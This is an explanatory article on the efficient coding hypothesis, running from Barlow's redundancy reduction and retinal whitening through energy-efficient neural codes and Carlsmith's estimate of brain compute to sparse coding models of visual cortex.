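# The efficient coding hypothesis and its use in comparing brains with AI systems

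## Redundancy reduction in sensory neurons

The efficient coding hypothesis is the claim that neurons encode natural signals to convey as much information as possible with a limited resource. Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, proposed it around 1960, soon after Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication had given scientists a way to measure information. The hypothesis was first used to explain the senses, especially vision. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, both to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the brain and to find interpretable features inside language models. The limited resource is signalling capacity in some versions of the hypothesis, and energy or the number of neurons active at once in others.

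### Spikes, activations and bits

Most neurons signal by spikes, brief electrical pulses that run along a nerve fibre. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information is in their timing and number. The number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate, measured in hertz. A unit in an artificial neural network outputs a single number for each input instead of spikes. Modellers often treat this number, called the unit's activation, as the counterpart of a firing rate. The match is rough because a firing rate can only be measured over a period of time.

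Information theory puts all such signals on a common scale. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one. The entropy of a signal is the average over its possible values:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because its outcomes are easier to predict. If a code has entropy H and can carry at most C bits (its capacity), its redundancy is 1 − H/C, the fraction of its capacity that carries no information. Redundancy arises when parts of a message predict one another or when a code uses some of its values more than others.

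Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, gives figures for the redundancy of written English. An alphabet of 27 symbols (the letters and the space) could carry 4.76 bits per symbol. The uneven use of letters lowers this to 4.03 bits, and the dependence of each letter on its neighbours lowers it to about 1.4, which makes English roughly 70% redundant. Television engineers in the 1950s estimated the redundancy of natural images at above 90%, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have nearly the same brightness.

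### Barlow's proposal

Barlow published the idea in *Sensory mechanisms, the reduction of redundancy, and intelligence* (1959) and more fully in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). In the later paper, he considered three possible purposes for sensory relays, the stages where one set of neurons passes signals to the next. A relay might detect a few key stimuli, as the frog's eye seems to detect small moving prey, or it might act as a gate controlled by other brain areas. In both cases, it would discard most of its input. Barlow preferred the third hypothesis, that relays recode their input to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Similarly, a newspaper doesn't report that the sun set last night because readers already assume it did.

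To make this exact, Barlow assumed a pathway without noise, in which each of F fibres either fires or stays silent in each of R time slots per second. If the average firing rate per fibre is I, the capacity is

C = −F R [ (I/R) log₂(I/R) + (1 − I/R) log₂(1 − I/R) ]

Capacity peaks when fibres fire in half of the time slots. Real firing rates are lower, so a code that uses fewer spikes has a smaller capacity, and the same information fills more of it. Barlow called the practical rule "economy of impulses", meaning that common inputs get outputs with few spikes and rare inputs get those with many. He admitted that the assumptions were too simple and perhaps "quite wide of the mark" as physiology.

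An example with two pixels illustrates the rule. Each pixel is on half the time, and the two agree 90% of the time. Their joint entropy is 1.47 bits, against a capacity of 2 bits, so the redundancy is about 27%. Two other signals can replace the pair, one giving the state of the first pixel and the other giving whether the two pixels differ.

| Pixels | Probability | Active units before | Recoded as (first pixel, differ?) | Active units after |
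|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.45 | 0 | off, off | 0 |
| on, on | 0.45 | 2 | on, off | 1 |
| on, off | 0.05 | 1 | on, on | 2 |
| off, on | 0.05 | 1 | off, on | 1 |

No information is lost, because the original pair can be recovered from the new one. The new signals are independent, so knowing the first pixel no longer helps to guess the other signal. The average number of active units drops from 1.0 to 0.6, the lowest average among the 24 reversible codes for two on/off signals.

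Whether redundancy has fallen depends on how one measures capacity. Two on/off units can still carry 2 bits, so by that measure 27% of the capacity remains unused. Atick points out that a code with independent elements does not by itself remove redundancy. It turns the correlation between units into uneven use of their on and off states, and here the "differ" unit is on only a tenth of the time. Barlow's formula assigns less capacity when the average firing rate is lower, so by his measure redundancy does fall, to about 17%.

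Barlow predicted that responses to usual stimuli would be weak, that the code would change when the statistics of the input change, and that single neurons might represent features that are complicated in physical terms. The "differ" unit is a small example of the last prediction, because it can't be described in terms of either pixel alone. Researchers are still studying the prediction about changing statistics. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) describes responsiveness to the distribution of natural stimuli as the key insight of the hypothesis.

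### A response curve from the fly's eye

Barlow's scheme covers signals that are on or off. For a cell whose output varies smoothly, similar reasoning predicts a specific response curve. In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) compared that curve with the responses of large monopolar cells in the blowfly. These cells sit just behind the light receptors of the compound eye and produce a graded voltage instead of spikes. They respond to contrast, which is the difference between the light at a point and the average light around it, divided by that average.

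Such a cell has only so many distinguishable response levels. If its response rises too steeply with contrast, many inputs push it to its limit and become indistinguishable. If the response rises too gently, the cell hardly ever reaches its upper levels. Without noise, the output has the most entropy when every level occurs equally often. Write p(c) for the probability density of contrast c in the fly's surroundings, and g(c) for the response. Equal use of all levels then requires

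g(c) = g_max ∫ p(c′) dc′, taken from the lowest contrast, −1, up to c

The integral is the cumulative distribution, the share of natural contrasts that lie at or below c. A contrast higher than 80% of those the fly sees should therefore produce 80% of the maximum response. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common, so the cell distinguishes most finely between contrasts in that range.

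Laughlin estimated p(c) from horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then recorded the cells' responses to sudden brightening and dimming around a steady background. The measured points fell close to the predicted curve. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* calls the match remarkable because the prediction comes entirely from the scenery, with no free parameters. However, the comparison scales responses to their maximum, so it tests the curve's shape but not its height. It also applies to bright light, where noise matters little.

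Laughlin's criterion also differs from Barlow's. A cell that uses every response level equally often fills its available capacity, whereas keeping impulses few, as Barlow proposed, leaves some capacity unused by design. The "differ" unit is silent nine-tenths of the time, so by Laughlin's standard it uses its capacity poorly.

### What noise changes

The number of photons reaching a receptor fluctuates by chance, and in dim light these fluctuations are large compared with the signal. Redundancy then becomes useful, because averaging the responses of two neighbouring receptors that receive nearly the same amount of light cancels some of the noise. Keeping only the difference between their responses would leave mostly noise.

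Atick and his colleague Redlich turned this into a quantitative theory of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Atick first breaks an image into striped patterns, from coarse (low spatial frequency f) to fine (high f). In natural scenes the power of these patterns falls off as 1/f², which is another way of saying that neighbouring points resemble one another. A filter that multiplies each pattern's amplitude by f therefore flattens the spectrum and removes the pairwise correlations, a step known as whitening. But photon noise has about the same power at every frequency, so this filter would also amplify the noise at high frequencies, where there is little signal.

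In the theory, the filter first smooths the image to reduce noise, then decorrelates the result. Its overall gain rises with spatial frequency f while signal outweighs noise, then falls. Signal power grows with the square of the light level, while photon noise power grows in proportion to it, so the peak moves towards coarser patterns as the light fades. In very dim light, the filter only smooths.

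This fits what physiologists had found in ganglion cells, the retinal neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. In bright light, light at the centre of the small patch a cell monitors has the opposite effect to light in the surrounding ring, so the cell signals roughly how much the centre differs from its surroundings. In dim light, the cells respond best to coarse patterns. Atick also compared the theory with the faintest contrasts that people can detect at different light levels, and the predicted curves followed the data with a single set of constants. This evidence is less direct because human thresholds depend on the whole visual system. Flies' responses to flashes also become slower and more prolonged in dim light, as averaging over time would require; *Principles of perceptual representation* credits this finding to van Hateren.

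### Tests with natural scenes

A more direct test is to show an animal natural scenes and record the signals its neurons send. Dan, Atick and Reid did this with anaesthetised cats in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996). They played films, including *Casablanca*, for 20 to 60 minutes while recording spikes from single cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. Slow changes dominate natural input over time, just as coarse patterns dominate it in space, so an efficient relay should flatten the temporal spectrum.

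Between 3 and 15 hertz, the power spectrum of the cells' responses to natural input was nearly flat. Across 51 cells, the smoothed spectra deviated from their midpoint by about 11% on average. Cells that fired randomly whatever the input would also produce a flat spectrum, so Dan and colleagues tested the cells with white noise, a flicker with no correlations over time. The spectra then sloped upwards, with an average deviation of about 51%, so the filtering suits natural input in particular. The whitening failed below 3 hertz and above 15 hertz. Dan and colleagues attribute the failure at low frequencies to the cells' short memory, under 200 milliseconds, and suggest that at high frequencies whitening would amplify noise.

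The experiment examined correlations over time in single cells of one type. It did not test whether different cells carry the same information, and evidence on that question supports the hypothesis much less. In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) recorded many ganglion cells at once from salamander retinas shown natural film clips. For each of 1,838 pairs, they measured how much information each cell carried about the film and how much the two carried jointly. They expressed the overlap as a fraction of the less informative cell's total, so 0 means the cells are independent and 1 means that one cell adds nothing to the other.

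Most pairs were nearly independent, though a few overlapped by as much as 50%. Among close neighbours, about 40% of pairs shared more than 5% of their information, and the team estimated that a typical cell had about 114 such partners. Together, these overlaps meant that the retina represented the information in an average cell about ten times over. This redundancy is surprising in the optic nerve. The commentary *Retinal Coding of Visual Scenes* describes its million or so fibres as the bottleneck of the visual pathway, where the fewest neurons carry the scene.

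Puchalla and colleagues extrapolated the tenfold figure from pairs of cells, using an assumed cell density, and it drops to about six if one counts only overlaps above 10%. They also note that theories that include noise predict only partial removal of redundancy. Leftover correlations in the films cannot explain most of the redundancy, because a random checkerboard flicker gave almost the same figure, 10.8. The redundancy comes largely from the wiring of the retina. It may protect against misfiring cells or make important signals stand out, though the team allows that it may have no benefit. Ganglion cells also overlap heavily in mammals such as cats and rabbits, not only in salamanders.

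### Barlow's revision

By then Barlow had given up part of the original claim. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) judged that it had put too much weight on compression and on economy in the number of neurons, partly because of anatomy. The two human optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. If capacity grows that much between eye and cortex and no new information enters, redundancy must rise.

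The other reason was that compressed codes are bad for learning. To learn that one event predicts another, an animal needs to know how often each occurs. In a tightly compressed code, many neurons are active at once and each helps represent many different events, so no single neuron's activity gives an accurate count of any one event. Distinguishing R events takes only log₂ R on/off units, but a simple model by Gardner-Medwin and Barlow needed about R units to count them reliably. For a thousand events, that means about a thousand units instead of ten.

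Barlow still considered redundancy important, because regularities in the input are an animal's main source of information about how its surroundings are put together. He now held that the brain should make these regularities explicit instead of deleting them. The two-pixel code already does this. In the raw pixels, the regularity is hidden in how often the two agree. After recoding, it is visible in the low firing rate of one unit, and because the signals are now independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the signals' individual probabilities. Barlow therefore kept the idea that a code should use few impulses but dropped the idea that it should use few neurons. Saving energy was a separate argument for using few impulses.

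### Three kinds of saving

The word "efficient" covers savings in channel capacity, in energy and in the number of active units. Descriptions of the hypothesis often don't distinguish between them. For example, *Natural scenes*, a research group's summary, lists energy, cells and wiring together as the resources that a sensory system invests. These savings can conflict, as a hundred of the pixel pairs from the earlier example show.

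| Code for 100 pixel pairs | Units needed | Units active on average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 200 | 100 |
| "First pixel" and "do they differ?" | 200 | 60 |
| Tightest possible compression | about 147 | about 73 |
| One unit for each state except "both off" | 300 | 55 |

All four codes carry the same 147 bits. The compressed code has the fewest units, but each is active half the time. The code with the fewest active units has 300 units in total, twice as many as the compressed code. Energy use depends on both the total number of units and the number active, because a silent neuron also needs upkeep. If upkeep took no energy, the 300-unit code would use the least. If upkeep took a tenth as much energy as activity, the "do they differ?" code would use the least, and if it took half as much, the compressed code would.

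## Energy-efficient codes and estimates of the brain's computing power

The best number of neurons to have active at once depends on how much energy an active neuron uses compared with a silent one. Levy and Baxter (1996) worked out this trade-off in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*. They extended Barlow's economy of impulses to include the energy a neuron uses to recover from a spike, relative to the energy it uses when inactive. When this energy is included, the codes with the largest capacity are generally no longer the best.

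### The best share of active neurons

The result for on/off neurons takes a few lines of calculus. Suppose a resting neuron uses 1 unit of energy per time slot and an active neuron uses r units. Each neuron is active with probability p, independently of the others. It then carries H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per slot and uses 1 + p(r − 1) units on average. The quantity to maximise is the number of bits per unit of energy:

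H(p) / (1 + p(r − 1))

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which requires

(1 + p(r − 1)) log₂((1 − p)/p) = (r − 1) H(p)

Writing out H(p) and cancelling terms leaves log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)^r

| Cost ratio r | Best p | Bits per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy at p = 0.5 | Neurons needed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.260 | 0.182 | 1.5 |
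| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 4.7 |

When an active neuron uses ten times as much energy as a resting one, the most energy-efficient code yields 43% more bits per unit of energy than a code with half the neurons active. At a ratio of 100, it yields about two and a half times as many, but it needs nearly five times as many neurons to carry the same information. This is consistent with Barlow's revised view, in which a code can save impulses by using more neurons.

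The formula assumes that a neuron's state always reflects its input. Real neurons sometimes fire by chance or fail to fire, and a code that is best without noise may have no special merit with it. A small extension of the model shows the effect. If chance flips each neuron's state in a fraction e of the time slots, every neuron loses H(e) bits, and the best share of active neurons becomes

p = (1 − p)^r × 2^((r − 1)H(e))

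For r = 10, errors in 1% of slots raise the best p from 0.165 to about 0.19, and errors in 5% raise it to about 0.27. The best p rises because noise removes most of the little information that a nearly silent neuron carries.

*Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* (2016) analyzes both noise and energy use in neurons whose response rises steadily with the stimulus. The best response curve depends on the available energy and the type of noise. The rule that Laughlin tested in the fly's eye, that a neuron should use all its response levels equally, is one special case. Predicting how active neurons should be therefore requires measurements of how much energy their activity uses.

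### What a spike costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Its cells get this energy from ATP, a molecule they make from glucose and oxygen. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites Laughlin and colleagues (1998), who estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit. One ATP molecule releases about 25 times that minimum, so the range is roughly 4,000 to 4 million ATP molecules per bit.

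Attwell and Laughlin (2001) drew up an energy budget for signalling in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's synapses. They predicted that at a mean firing rate of 4 hertz, neurons would use far more of this energy than glia, the brain's other cells. Lennie (2003) instead started with the energy that the human cortex uses and estimated how many spikes it could support. After upkeep, about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per minute remain for spikes. The cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, and restoring the ions that move during one spike takes about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. The average firing rate is therefore about 0.16 hertz, or one spike per neuron every six seconds.

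Lennie found an average firing rate of only 0.94 hertz, even with assumptions that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. A cortical average of 1.8 hertz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may favour the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

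Lennie's figures also allow a rough check on the formula. Spiking takes 13% of the cortex's energy, and keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes 28%. At Lennie's estimated rate of 0.16 spikes per second, one spike uses about as much energy as three seconds of rest. With time slots of 10 milliseconds, r is about 300 and the best p is 0.014, or 1.4 spikes per second. That is nine times Lennie's estimate, and noise would widen the gap. The formula correctly predicts that most neurons are silent at any moment, but it doesn't predict how often they fire.

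### When energy runs short

Treating a neuron's energy use as a fixed amount per spike is also too simple. *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes under Metabolic Stress* (Hung, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) cites a budget in which spikes account for only 22% of a neuron's ATP use. Pumping out the ions that enter when signals arrive from other neurons uses half, and countering a steady leak of sodium uses another 20%, so a neuron can save energy without firing less.

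Padamsey and colleagues found that neurons in the visual cortex of mice on a long-term restricted diet fired about as often as before, but each incoming signal let in less current. The cells also rested closer to the voltage at which they fire, so smaller inputs could still trigger spikes, but so could random fluctuations. As a result, the neurons' tuning curves, which plot firing rate against the stimulus, became flatter. The mice could still see coarse patterns but could no longer tell fine details apart.

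Hung and colleagues built a model of this adaptation. The variance of each neuron's firing is its mean rate times a noise factor η, which grows as the energy budget E shrinks. Each neuron must keep its average rate, while the budget limits the height of the tuning curves through an exponent α of at least 1. For a population that conveys as much information as possible, the solution is

height ∝ E^(1/α), width ∝ E^(−1/α), Fisher information ∝ E^(3/α) / η

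In the simplest case, α = 1, cutting the energy budget by a fifth makes the tuning curves 20% lower and 25% wider. Fisher information, which measures how well the neurons' responses distinguish two nearly identical stimuli, then falls by about half, even without counting the extra noise. Earlier models that limited firing rates predicted either lower curves or wider ones, but not both.

In this model, energy use and precision both fall while the number of spikes stays the same. The number of spikes is therefore an imperfect guide to how much information neurons carry, which matters for estimates of the brain's computing power based on spikes.

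### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made such an estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving that wanted to forecast when advanced AI might arrive. The question was how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task that the brain can do, given the right software. The unit was FLOP/s, floating point operations (such as additions or multiplications of numbers) per second. The main method counted the signals that arrive at synapses:

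10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith based his firing rate largely on metabolic estimates and treated Lennie's 0.94 hertz as an overestimate. Earlier authors often assumed much higher rates. Bostrom (1998), for example, used 100 hertz and estimated about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At Lennie's 0.16 hertz, the same calculation would give a little over 10¹⁴.

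The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike covers a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount. The high figure of 100 covers a more detailed model of how that effect changes over time, with some room for other complications. Carlsmith allowed a similar amount for learning.

The result is sensitive to how often synapses need updating:

| Assumption | Synapse updates per second | FLOP/s at 1 FLOP each | FLOP/s at 100 FLOPs each |
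|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 spike per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| 10 spikes per second | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, depending on the model's level of detail. With 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But these calculations run at every time step, whether or not the neuron fires, so a lower firing rate wouldn't reduce the compute they need. The energy argument therefore limits only the synaptic part of the estimate, unless the model can process inputs in batches, as one of Carlsmith's advisers suggested.

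Carlsmith also used energy as evidence about learning and glia. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which suggests that learning doesn't multiply the total computation many times over. A non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia don't do most of the processing. Carlsmith was cautious about the learning argument because a process that uses little energy in a cell can still take many FLOPs to simulate.

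### Silent synapses

The first two rows of the table rest on what Carlsmith called the "sparse FLOPs assumption", that a synapse needs no computation while it waits for a spike. The assumption makes sense if nothing relevant changes at a silent synapse, because a program could skip it. Some brain simulations work this way, but others update every synapse at every time step, and that alone adds a few orders of magnitude to the computation required.

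Skipping inactive units is difficult in practice. AI hardware often multiplies by zero when a unit is inactive, which takes as much work as any other multiplication. Carlsmith noted that some newer chips avoid this waste, and he considered the waste an engineering problem rather than a basic feature of what the brain does.

In Levy and Baxter's model, r is the ratio of the energy a neuron uses when active to the energy it uses when silent. For a machine that does no computation for silent synapses, the equivalent ratio is infinite. If the machine instead updates all its synapses at every step, r is 1 and inactivity saves no energy. The brain lies in between, because a silent neuron still uses energy to maintain its voltage. A code that is energy-efficient in the brain may therefore be inefficient on a particular chip.

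### A limit from thermodynamics

Carlsmith also used energy to derive a limit that doesn't depend on firing rates. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, which would limit a computer using the same power to about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second.

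This isn't a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run backwards. Carlsmith therefore also had to assume that a useful operation in the brain releases at least as much heat as erasing one bit, and that one FLOP can stand in for that operation. The first assumption looks safe for spikes, since a single cortical spike releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. The second is less certain because it depends on how neurons compute.

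The 20-watt figure may also be far too high a budget for computation. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts of ATP, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. A budget of 0.1 watts would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ erasures per second, roughly 200 times fewer than 20 watts would, though this counts only the cortex and depends on how one separates computing from communicating. On these figures, a code with few spikes saves energy mainly on sending signals, so we can infer little from it about how much computation the neurons do.

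Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. At the time, a V100 graphics processor, which cost about $10,000, could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith warned that a real machine would also need enough memory and bandwidth, and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus on these questions.

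### Does the inference hold?

An energy-saving code shows that spikes take a lot of energy, but not how little computation a task requires. Carlsmith acknowledged this gap and aimed to find an amount of computing power that would be enough, rather than the minimum. Even that amount is hard to estimate by counting parts. Applying the same method to a V100 GPU, by counting one FLOP per clock tick for each of its 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity.

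Estimates for the retina show a similar gap. Moravec, a robotics researcher, assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve carries ten detections of edges or motion per second, each requiring 100 calculations. This gives 10⁹ calculations per second for the whole retina. More recent neural networks that predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when scaled up to a whole retina. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, and scaling up the networks' figures is uncertain. But part of the difference may arise because Moravec estimated the computation needed for a visual task, while the networks reproduce the cells' spikes.

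Other evidence suggests that counting spikes could underestimate the brain's computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a network running at about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Across the brain, that would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, though a smaller network might imitate the neuron model equally well. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded five to ten times as many spikes in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, as in cell bodies. If dendritic spikes do part of the computing, counting only the spikes that neurons send to one another would miss it.

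Natural selection may have exploited physical processes that are easy for cells to carry out but take a lot of computation to simulate, which would raise estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. But evolution also had to work with slow, unreliable parts, a limited energy supply and a small genome, and it couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. Engineers face fewer of these constraints, so they may find ways to do the same tasks with less computation. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more persuasive overall.

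One of those arguments is that the brain's code may be redundant, using many noisy neurons to represent a single quantity that a digital computer can store once. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If so, a machine might not need to reproduce every spike. However, this argument is in tension with the efficient coding hypothesis, because a more efficient code uses fewer spikes but a machine can leave out fewer of them.

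## Sparse coding in visual cortex and in image networks

A brain that saves energy by keeping most neurons silent needs a code that can represent a scene with only a few active neurons. Decorrelation in the retina doesn't provide such a code, because it removes only the correlations between pairs of pixels, while an edge makes many pixels depend on one another at once.

### Why pairwise correlations miss edges

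Three on/off pixels can be redundant even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose that either all three are off or exactly two are on, and that these four patterns are equally common. Any two pixels then take their four joint states equally often, so they are uncorrelated. But the states of any two determine the state of the third, so the three pixels carry 2 bits instead of 3. A filter that removes pairwise correlations has none to remove here, so the redundancy remains.

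In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that lines and edges pose the same problem. They took an image of squiggly lines, measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and generated a new image with matching statistics, but the lines did not reappear. When they instead matched the joint statistics of all nine pixels in 3 × 3 blocks, the new image did contain short oriented strokes.

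Principal component analysis (PCA) has the same limitation. It finds uncorrelated patterns that account for as much of the variance as possible. On patches of natural images, most of these patterns spread across the whole patch. PCA gives patterns that look identical to these when it is applied to images with the same pairwise correlations but no edges.

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first cortical area to process visual signals. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual scene that affects its firing, along with the arrangement of light and dark it responds to there. The receptive fields of V1's "simple cells" are localised (confined to a small region), oriented (elongated in one direction) and bandpass (tuned to detail within a certain range of sizes).

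### Learning a sparse code

In the same year, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* showed that an algorithm could learn such receptive fields from photographs. The model treats an image patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The set of patterns, called a dictionary, is the same for every patch. The weights aᵢ change from patch to patch and stand for the activity of neurons. The algorithm looks for the patterns and weights that minimise

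E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the first sum runs over all pixels. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on activity. The constant λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code, and σ sets the scale of the weights. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S(x), with similar results. All three favour activity concentrated in a few units. With S(x) = |x| and σ = 1, for example, the weights (2, 0) incur a penalty of 2, while (1.41, 1.41), which has the same sum of squares, incurs 2.83.

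The algorithm alternates between inference and learning. During inference, it holds the patterns fixed and adjusts the weights for each patch until they settle:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much patterns i and j overlap. An active unit therefore suppresses units with similar patterns, while the last term pushes every weight towards zero. During learning, the algorithm changes each pattern slightly:

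Δφᵢ = η ⟨(I − Î) aᵢ⟩

where Î is the reconstructed patch, η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. Each pattern moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed while its unit was active. The algorithm also rescales the patterns to keep the variance of every weight the same. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by making the patterns larger and the weights smaller.

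Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten whitened photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The patterns started out random and settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all became localised, oriented and bandpass, although the training used no recordings from neurons. They matched simple cells closely but not exactly. The patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5.

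### More neurons, fewer of them active

V1 has far more neurons than incoming fibres, which was one of Barlow's reasons for giving up compression as the goal. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that in macaques, about 30 neurons of the lateral geniculate nucleus supply a small V1 module of some 4,000 neurons. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* cites an estimate of 25 to 50 output fibres for each input fibre in cats and primates.

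An overcomplete dictionary has more patterns, and so more neurons, than the data have dimensions, which allows fewer neurons to be active at once. Take an image of two pixels and a dictionary of unit-length patterns, one for each pixel. Representing two equally bright pixels takes two active neurons, each with a weight of 1. Adding a third pattern, in which both pixels are equally bright, reduces this to one active neuron with a weight of 1.41.

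The example also shows how a sparse code differs from a linear filter. The unit for the first pixel responds when only that pixel is lit, but not when both are, because the third unit then represents the whole image. A linear filter for the first pixel would respond equally in both cases. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, proposed that this competition between units explains the weak non-linearities physiologists had observed in simple cells.

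The number of neurons a sparse code needs depends on the penalty. The penalty |x| limits total activity, whereas other penalties come closer to counting the active units. With about the same number of units active, Rentzeperis and colleagues needed roughly 5,000 units with the |x| penalty to reconstruct images as well as 500 units did with a penalty closer to counting. They argue that the brain should limit the number of active neurons, because communication takes much more energy than computation in the cortex. But they acknowledge that if energy use depended only on the number of spikes, limiting total activity would be optimal. The choice therefore depends on whether activating a neuron uses a fixed amount of energy in addition to the energy used by its spikes.

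### Recordings from visual cortex

In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 in awake macaques that looked freely at natural scenes or saw stimuli that simulated natural viewing. When the stimulus extended beyond a neuron's classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire, individual neurons became more selective, activity across the population became sparser, and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. Competition between units with overlapping patterns would have similar effects, although Vinje and Gallant found that stimulation outside the classical receptive field sometimes excited a neuron instead of suppressing it.

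Electrodes can miss neurons that rarely fire. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) instead used a fluorescent signal to follow many V1 neurons at once in awake monkeys viewing natural images. They found very sparse activity. Sparse activity alone doesn't show that V1 minimises anything like Olshausen and Field's objective function, because a limited energy supply would keep most neurons silent under many different codes.

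The early models did less well on a more specific test, the shapes of receptive fields. Ringach compared simple cells in macaques with the patterns learned by independent component analysis (ICA), a close relative of sparse coding that makes the weights as statistically independent as it can. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* recounts that the two differed in important ways. Rehn and Sommer later obtained a better match by replacing a penalty similar to |x| with one that enforced stronger sparsity.

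Rentzeperis and colleagues used other recordings from macaques and found that both kinds of penalty could produce the mostly round or slightly elongated shapes of real receptive fields if the code was not too sparse. They suggest their result may differ because they tried a wider range of sparsity levels or used a different optimisation method. With every penalty, however, most learned units responded to a narrow range of orientations, whereas macaque neurons vary from narrowly to broadly tuned in roughly equal proportions. Enlarging the dictionary from 500 to 2,000 units broadened the tuning but did not remove the difference.

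Dictionary size also affects which shapes appear. *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) found new types beyond the usual striped patches as the number of patterns approached ten times the number of dimensions. Researchers can adjust the penalty, the sparsity level and the dictionary size, so a match with V1 is weaker evidence than the match with the fly's response curve, which Laughlin predicted with no free parameters.

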